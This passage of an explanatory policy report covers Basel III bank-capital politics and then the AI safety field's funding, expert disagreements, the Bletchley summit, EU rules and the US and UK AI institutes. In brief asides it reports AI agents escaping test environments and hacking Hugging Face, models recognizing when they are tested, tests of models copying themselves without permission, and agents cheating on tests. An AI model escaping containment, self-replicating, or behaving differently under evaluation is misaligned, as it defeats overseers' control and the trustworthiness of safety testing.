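The committee finished the last part of Basel III, which bankers call the "endgame", in December 2017. It partly reversed what the IIF had won in 2000 by preventing a bank's own models from bringing its capital requirement more than 27.5 percent below what the standard method would give.

American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It would have stopped large banks from using their own models for credit risk and operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and lawsuits. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the whole package would have applied to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed estimated that it would raise those banks' requirement for common equity, the strongest form of capital, by 16 percent.

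The banks fought this one publicly. Their trade groups bought television advertisements, including some during professional football games, telling viewers that mortgages and small business loans would cost more. The heads of the largest banks made the same argument at a Senate hearing in December 2023, and the industry threatened to sue. Civil rights and housing groups worried about home loans for buyers with small down payments, and companies that build wind and solar farms feared losing investment from banks.

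This reversed the relation between business and publicity that Culpepper describes. It also went against Lall's view that insiders would find it harder to capture an agreement that had to pass through a well-informed domestic stage. The domestic stage gave the banks a second chance, and they brought the public in themselves. Most viewers had no opinion about operational risk until an advertisement connected it to their mortgage. The banks were also united, because the proposal raised requirements for regional and giant banks alike. In Basel II, small banks had opposed the large ones.

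The plan failed partly because of lobbying and partly because experts disagreed about it. Fed governors Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted against the proposal before the campaign had properly started. Critics argued that American banks already held plenty of capital and that higher requirements would push lending toward more loosely supervised investment funds. In March 2024 Powell, then the Fed's chairman, told Congress to expect broad changes. That September Michael Barr, the governor in charge of supervision, described a new plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, but regulators could not agree to publish it before President Trump returned to office.

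Barr gave up the supervision post in early 2025 but stayed on as a governor, and Trump replaced him with Bowman, a former community banker. Trump could choose who led the work on capital despite the legal protection that has kept the president from dictating interest rates.

| Plan | Change in required capital | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | Up 16 percent for the affected companies | Regulators dropped it |
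| September 2024 plan | Up 9 percent for the largest banks | Regulators never formally proposed it |
| Rules adopted or proposed since November 2025, taken together | Down 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank | Some are in force and others await a final vote |

The first two figures come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) and measure common equity. The third, from the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, measures Tier 1 capital, which is slightly broader, against the rules of November 2025. The figures are not exactly comparable, but the direction is clear.

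In November 2025 regulators loosened the limit on total borrowing for the largest banks, a change the Federal Reserve (2025) expected to lower their parent companies' Tier 1 requirements by less than 2 percent. In March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes them as lowering requirements for banks of all sizes to encourage lending. Under the new proposals, only banks with at least $700 billion in assets would have to follow the whole endgame package. The regulators said capital would fall modestly and stay well above its pre-crisis level, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

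The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), would still end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, a change the large banks had opposed for years. Banks could use their own models for trading risk only with a supervisor's approval, desk by desk. This affects American banks less than it seems to, because since the crisis the largest have had to calculate their requirements with both models and a standard method and meet the stricter result. According to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), a single calculation would replace the two. Supervisors have largely won the argument over who should measure the risk of a loan, but the banks have done better on how much capital they must hold against it.

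The banks will also be able to comment on the supervisors' own models. Every year the Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set part of its capital requirement. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September the board voted 6 to 1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios annually. Publishing the models and scenarios lets outside researchers find mistakes, but banks have far more money than anyone else to spend looking for the ones that raise their requirements.

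On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The rules would take effect two quarters after adoption (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, 2026).

The European Union began applying most of the endgame package in January 2025, but by the middle of that year it had postponed the part on trading risk to January 2027 so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. The Bank of England moved its main starting date to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the United States as a reason. Congress took a similar position in the 1980s, when it refused to raise American banks' capital unless foreign banks did the same.

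## Who makes up the AI safety network and what it has won

The supervisors who wrote the Basel rules relied on banks for their data. People who want rules for advanced AI are often even closer to the companies those rules would cover, because many of them work there. They worry mainly that future AI systems could escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

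### People and money

By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy. The count includes about 75 people at the UK institute, 50 at the European Commission's AI Office and 40 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The count relies partly on guesses, misses many university researchers and Chinese groups, and is out of date, since research fellowships alone expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

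Some people in the network check AI companies' systems from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) traces Redwood's money to Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder.

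The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which gives rough estimates for thirteen funders as of November 1.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expects to give in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
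| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Eight others | $62 million | $238 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total and expects to supply a little over half in 2026. These shares are approximate because some funders give to each other and Coefficient's 2026 figure also covers other catastrophic risks. Not all of its money comes from one couple, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. Still, few policy fields depend so heavily on one foundation. The field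 is also better funded than nuclear policy, where Toma put private giving at about $47 million a year.

The next large donors will probably be people who got rich from AI. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. The field would then depend less on Facebook money and more on the companies its researchers test, and a fall in AI share prices would shrink the evaluators' budgets. Astralis has avoided this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

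### How well the network fits Haas's definition

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, describes an "AI safety epistemic community" held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper uses the term for a group with clear shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Peter Haas also required shared causal beliefs and a common policy aim, so a group can meet the paper's definition but not his.

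The network most resembles an epistemic community in its shared values. Ahmed and colleagues trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter greatly. Effective altruists treat preventing human extinction as a moral priority, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes much of the field's direction to them. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects. His fund closed when his exchange collapsed, but the community kept its commitments and continued to grow. Researchers in "AI ethics", who concentrate on the harms AI already causes, mostly belong to a separate and sometimes hostile community.

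Causal beliefs are less uniform. Most members think that training can give an AI system goals its developers did not intend, and that a capable enough system might resist correction. They differ on how likely this is and how it would happen. Outside the network, opinion varies even more. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Severin Field's smaller 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts who have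 not heard the network's main arguments, though others have heard them and are unpersuaded.

The network is weakest on shared tests of validity. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only rater, but even the statistical upper limit for the share with independent checks was about 28 percent. One possible reason, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, is that the researchers built an intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

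Members also want different policies. PauseAI wants to halt the most advanced AI work, while many laboratory employees want to continue it with better safeguards. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 prominent experts discussed the community's mistakes. According to Transformer, Daniel Filan of METR compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies.

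Haas allowed that part of a divided profession could qualify as an epistemic community, and the same approach makes sense for AI safety. The people who want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and outsiders to check the results, come closer to his definition than the whole field does.

### Rival experts and the ozone comparison

Some of the network's critics are experts too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization founded on a different view. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed of change in human organizations will limit its effects. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a way to shorten them.

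They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and safety advocates who share that expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress toward it. Part of the dispute is testable, because both camps would have to take notice if AI agents began to do open-ended research well.

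This disagreement makes ozone a poor comparison. A minister who doubted the ozone models in 1987 could still see that cutting CFC use would put less chlorine in the stratosphere. The cut might have proved unnecessary, but nobody seriously expected it to damage the ozone layer.

AI experts disagree about which kind of action would help, so the advice a minister received would depend on which experts she asked. For example, a government could focus on keeping the most capable models out of public hands or on securing hospitals and power companies against AI-assisted attacks. Someone who expects a powerful system to overwhelm every defense would choose the first. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they would put much more effort into the second.

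Measurements are also harder to get. Aircraft could fly into the ozone hole and sample its chemistry, but nobody can safely cause a loss of control over AI to see how it happens. Laboratory tests help, but AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

The camps do agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brought together writers from both sides, including forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. The writers supported transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track the technology, and they opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own. Advocates can fairly claim broad expert support for these measures, but not for a pause.

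Nuclear arms control is a closer match to AI safety than ozone is, since the arms controllers could not test their theory either. In a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew on Emanuel Adler's study of them and argued that organized epistemic communities can help bring about arms control and that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon. He also thought that many military AI systems would remain prone to accidents even if governments promised human control. Adler's case gives some support to the hope that experts can act before a catastrophe provides evidence. But expert opponents later took the arms controllers' places in government, and a theory is easier to replace this way when it cannot be tested.

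### An attempt to build consensus

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment meant to establish what AI experts agree on. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

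Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but the writers kept full control of the text. Neither the writers nor the panel endorses any policy. The writers say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

Three of the network's critics helped to produce the report, Kapoor and Bommasani as members of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their participation makes its description of the evidence more credible, but probably also explains why it could not recommend much. Staying out of policy may also protect the report. The Office of Technology Assessment took the same approach and gained few defenders by it, but the report has more than one government behind it. Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominating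 countries, but not the United States. Britain's institute provides much of the staff, so the report is vulnerable if the British government changes its mind.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, praised the first edition as the best available summary of the evidence but argued that summarizing evidence is different from forming a consensus. He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build a consensus by borrowing from the IPCC, whose authors debate each finding and use standard terms for how sure they are. Borrowing from the IPCC could also bring the government control that Haas complained of.

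### How the Bletchley summit happened

The summit is the network's clearest win, and its timing makes its causes fairly easy to examine. Experts had been preparing for years. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes new research centers, a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the safe development of AI, and a set of principles that several thousand researchers signed after a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California.

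On March 29, 2023, the British government published a plan for regulating AI that proposed no new regulator and gave catastrophic risks little space. A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had released an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed "existential threats". Six days later the same three executives joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. On June 7 Sunak announced the summit.

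Within about ten weeks, the government's position changed to one that closely matched what the network had been saying. But ChatGPT, released the previous November, had already made AI prominent, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on it. Company executives may have persuaded him as much as the scientists did. Some of these executives belonged to the network and also ran businesses that stood to benefit if governments treated them as responsible partners.

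In May 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, began its own talks on AI, with possible topics including copyright and disinformation. Some international process would therefore probably have happened without the safety network. But Britain's summit concentrated on the network's subjects, which were losing control of advanced systems and the use of those systems in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Experts seem to have shaped the summit's content more than its timing, much as Jeffrey Knopf found for arms control.

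The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the Bletchley summit that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no binding duties, so the summit did not test whether experts could win against active industry opposition.

The summits' emphasis on safety did not last. Later hosts named theirs the AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (India, 2026). Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke in 2023 of threats to humanity as a whole, with her successor, J.D. Vance, who told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The scientific report and the UK institute have outlasted the summits' focus on safety.

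### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's rules are more valuable to the network because companies must obey them. Researchers helped write the ethics guidelines that preceded the law, and *Activism by the AI Community* records that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager expected to build the regulation on their work. But the Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no section on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

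The Future of Life Institute and others asked lawmakers to cover these models. Member governments were drafting provisions on them by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that public excitement was not the only reason for the provisions. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed stricter duties. That November France, Germany and Italy objected, as French and German AI start-ups lobbied against binding rules.

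The compromise of December 2023 requires every provider to document its models and have a policy on copyright. Publishers and artists had wanted the copyright duty more than safety researchers had. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

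The duties began in August 2025. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted a code of practice for complying with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk uses left the duties in place, but they will face a harder test when the Commission tries to make a large company change or withdraw a model.

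### Many worried people, few members

Public alarm about AI rose in the autumn of 2026, but the organized base remains small. The nuclear freeze movement, the best comparison, brought about a million people to New York in 1982. When protesters against the AI race gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. PauseAI had about 20 full-time staff in 2025.

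Far more people support AI safety rules than turn out to demand them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. By October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), voters wanted AI regulated, and political committees that support safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. These committees need donors rather than members, so their growth is weak evidence of how many people would act.

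Larger organizations have begun to endorse AI safety statements. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious and parents' groups, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The teachers' union alone has about 1.8 million members, but they joined it for reasons that have little to do with AI, and signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a union. If Congress threatened to cut the budget for testing AI models, the union would have to decide whether to defend it with money and political favors that it could use for schools instead.

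## The US and UK AI safety institutes under new governments

The US and UK governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, because they wanted their own scientists to examine the most advanced models. Neither legislature passed a law to create one. The American institute costs about $10 million a year, and the British one costs about eight times as much. Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024 and got another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the summer of 2026. The United States changed presidents in January 2025. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025, and they have fared very differently since.

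### The American institute loses its order and its name

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write testing guidelines. The department put its new AI Safety Institute inside NIST. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement, but the institute stayed open because the department could run it without an executive order.

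Most of the US institute's staff had less protection because the office was so new that they were still on probation. Axios reported in February 2025 that the administration was including them in its mass firings of probationary employees. It was unclear whether officials disliked the institute's work or were firing whoever was easiest to fire. The institute's staff had not been invited to that month's Paris summit, where Vice President Vance dismissed talk of AI safety.

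In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back "under the guise of national security". He also promised that the center would keep evaluating commercial AI systems and ensure they remained secure. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited it to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public.

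For about a year the record mostly supported him. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what a model could do. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the institute access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in 2024, and the institute had since renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's instructions.

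### Washington in 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, and he lasted four days. The department told Mitchell that it had changed its mind about Burns while he was still joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him.

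On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of classified testing before a wider release. He assigned the design of the tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public evaluations while the government carried out the order. Some officials thought the order gave the institute's existing work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story.

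There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could help hackers, and a detailed account of what it can break into might help them too. But the ban seems to have had an exception. The institute's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the institute keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) praised its reports on the weaknesses of another Chinese developer's models, and the administration presumably found this use of public testing easier to accept.

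The institute also had little say in the year's biggest decision. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The institute had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the outcome. Transformer has some reason to want a stronger institute, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety field. Still, its account fits the others. It is also close to what realists and political economists would expect, with a large company taking its complaint to a cabinet member and the institute's director holding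 technical meetings after the decision.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Commerce Department said it had always meant his appointment to be temporary and expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not done so by early November, and Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was also doing the job.

The institute got its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, that autumn. The new name is poor evidence of any change in its work. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the renaming to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". On September 29, Trump ordered the whole executive branch to stop using the word.

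In an Associated Press report published by ABC News on November 8, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had become the US institute's informal supervisor. Critics feared that officials would alter or bury findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute attention and money. Both could happen. President Nixon's science advisers also had access to the president, and they lost it when he stopped wanting their advice.

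### From safety to security in Britain

Britain's Labour government inherited the AI Safety Institute from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on how AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

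When Sunak's government launched the UK institute in 2023, it listed social harms such as bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would study. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programs in his department would deal with bias, and that future risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He therefore removed bias, a subject that mattered most to AI ethics researchers, from the institute's work but kept the risks from AI models themselves, which mattered most to the AI safety network.

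The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now, a research group that often criticizes large technology companies, argued that putting advanced models into military systems itself creates security risks. On the day the institute was renamed, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, giving the government a commercial interest in a company that its institute tests.

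The AI Security Institute's later work is a better guide to its priorities than its name. Its May 2025 research agenda included alignment and control, according to techUK (2025), a technology trade association. It has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers without permission, and in April 2026 it published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos. It does not publish all its methods, because some are sensitive.

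Burnham's government then increased the UK institute's funding. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute. If the government spread that over three years, it would add about $54 million a year, more than five times what Congress gives the American institute.

### The letter of November 29

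On Saturday, November 28, 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him in a letter dated the next day, and on Monday he read two passages of it to a parliamentary committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

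Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the principles he wants in the agreement, including checks on developers by independent experts. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

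The letter probably did not change his mind by itself, since it reached him only the day before he spoke. He had said in September that AI would top his G20 agenda. He told the committee that his statement also came from talks with other leaders and with AI companies, some of whom wanted governments to step in. Another reason was a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, which he thought attackers had carried out with AI tools. But he had also been talking to the institute before the letter arrived, and he asked it to publish its warning. Nothing he has announced so far requires companies to do anything.

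The institute cannot require anything of companies either. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. That month, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

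### The two institutes compared

Published comparisons of the US and British budgets differ mainly because they count US funding differently. The Associated Press counts the $10 million that Congress provides and puts the British budget at about eight times that, or $80 million. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a US total of $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million.

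| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An office of NIST, with no law of its own | Part of the science department, with no law of its own |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million, before the extra £120 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Leadership since September 2025 | One director removed after four days, one who resigned after three months, then an acting director | An interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, then de Zoete and Burnikell |
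| Publications | Officials paused public evaluations in June 2026, with at least one later assessment of a Chinese model, and by November the institute had stopped publishing its research | Continuing, with some methods kept secret |
| Remit | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, rival countries' models, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, criminal misuse, and AI systems that act on their own |
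| Influence on decisions | Little in the June 2026 action against Anthropic's models | Part of the advice behind Burnham's November statement |

Leadership also changed at the British institute. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

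### Did the turn to security save the work?

One view is that "security" was a new label that let the same scientists continue their work under politicians who disliked the word "safety". The other is that the institutes lost their purpose with the change, because a security agency looks for foreign enemies and criminals and may stop checking whether domestic companies' products are dangerous. If the second view were right, the institutes should have done less research on loss of control of AI after the renaming, and criticized domestic companies' models less.

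Loss of control stayed on Britain's research agenda and was the main subject of the letter to Burnham, 21 months after the renaming. Britain did give up the study of bias, and people who thought an AI safety institute should protect job applicants from unfair software have good reason to say that the institute abandoned them.

The American record is mixed. According to its web page, the institute limits its unclassified tests to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and its job includes helping American standards dominate abroad. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which will now promote American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). By November, the Associated Press reported, the institute had stopped publishing its research. But Transformer's sources said in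 the summer of 2026 that it was still testing advanced models, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, was still its head of AI safety. Its web page still has a post on how AI agents cheat on tests, a typical concern of the safety network. Peter Haas expected experts with government posts to keep their ideas alive in this way.

The American institute kept much of its work but lost much of its influence. The renaming probably did not cause that loss, since the institute signed agreements with three more companies eleven months later. Its influence suffered most when Mythos made AI an urgent security problem, because a small civilian measurement office was then competing with the Treasury and the National Security Agency, which had more power and could claim the subject as their own. The British institute already worked closely with the intelligence agencies, so the same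 emergency made it more useful.

The American institute has also had defenders, including OpenAI, which called for a stronger institute shortly before the publication ban. A developer may well prefer one office of competent testers to several agencies with overlapping demands, which gives the institute a small constituency of the kind Patashnik describes. But the institute tests the companies that defend it, and they would have less reason to defend it if it became strict.

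### Why the comparison is imperfect

Trump came to office determined to undo Biden's AI policy, while no British government has wanted to close the UK institute. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it. The institute has therefore survived changes of government, but it has not yet faced a hostile one.

The funding gap between the two institutes predates the renaming of either. In 2023, Sunak's government promised £100 million to the task force that became the UK institute, so Britain's higher spending did not require a change of policy.

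The largest AI companies are mostly American, and a decision in Washington can take a product worth billions of dollars off the market. Cabinet members, rival companies and White House aides all want a say in such decisions. Britain has less power over those companies, so fewer powerful people compete with its institute for the prime minister's attention. As written, the June order against Anthropic also covered British testers, which shows how much the institute's work depends on American decisions.

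A British prime minister usually commands a majority in Parliament, so an institute he trusts needs few other supporters. Burnham has promoted the British institute, but he could just as easily neglect it. The American institute answers to a department, depends on Congress for money and now reportedly takes direction from the White House.

Both governments faced the same alarming events in 2026, when AI models from American companies escaped their test environments. Burnham's government added money for outside testing. Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact and did not say how officials would check compliance.

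### What a law would protect

A bill before the House Science Committee, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American institute's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the institute. The bill would not have ruled out most of what has gone wrong since 2025.

| What happened | Would a law establishing the institute have prevented it? |
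|---|---|
| Trump revoked the 2023 order | No, but the institute would not have depended on a department's goodwill to stay open |
| The administration targeted staff on probation | Probably not |
| A director lost his job after four days | Probably not, unless the law gave the director job protection that courts would uphold |
| Officials stopped public evaluations | Only if the law required publication |
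| Other agencies took over the design of classified tests | Only if the law gave that work to the institute |
| Funding stayed near $10 million | No, because Congress decides each year how much to pay |

The last row describes how Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, whose founding law is still in force. A founding law doesn't protect staff either. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by law in 2018, and the Brennan Center reports that Trump's administration has since cut its staff by a third. A law protecting a director from being fired also might not hold up, since the Supreme Court let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

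A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and move the institute out of NIST. The institute would license independent auditors, and the most advanced developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The auditors would need the institute to do business, which would give it defenders other than AI companies. The draft stalled over a clause that would override state laws.

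The campaign group ControlAI says the British government promised, in its response to an AI plan published in January 2025, to put the institute on a statutory footing. The institute is still part of the science department. A British law would protect it less than an American one, since a government with a majority can repeal its predecessor's laws fairly easily, though it would have to do so in public. A law could do more for the institute's access to models. If it required companies to hand over new models for testing, Anthropic could not simply decline while it wanted to do business in Britain.

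## Industry money against AI regulation

The binding American safety rules for the most advanced AI systems come from three state legislatures, not from the US institute. AI companies and investors have fought such rules in statehouses, in Congress and in the 2026 elections.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode, so this was the AI safety network's own bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties.

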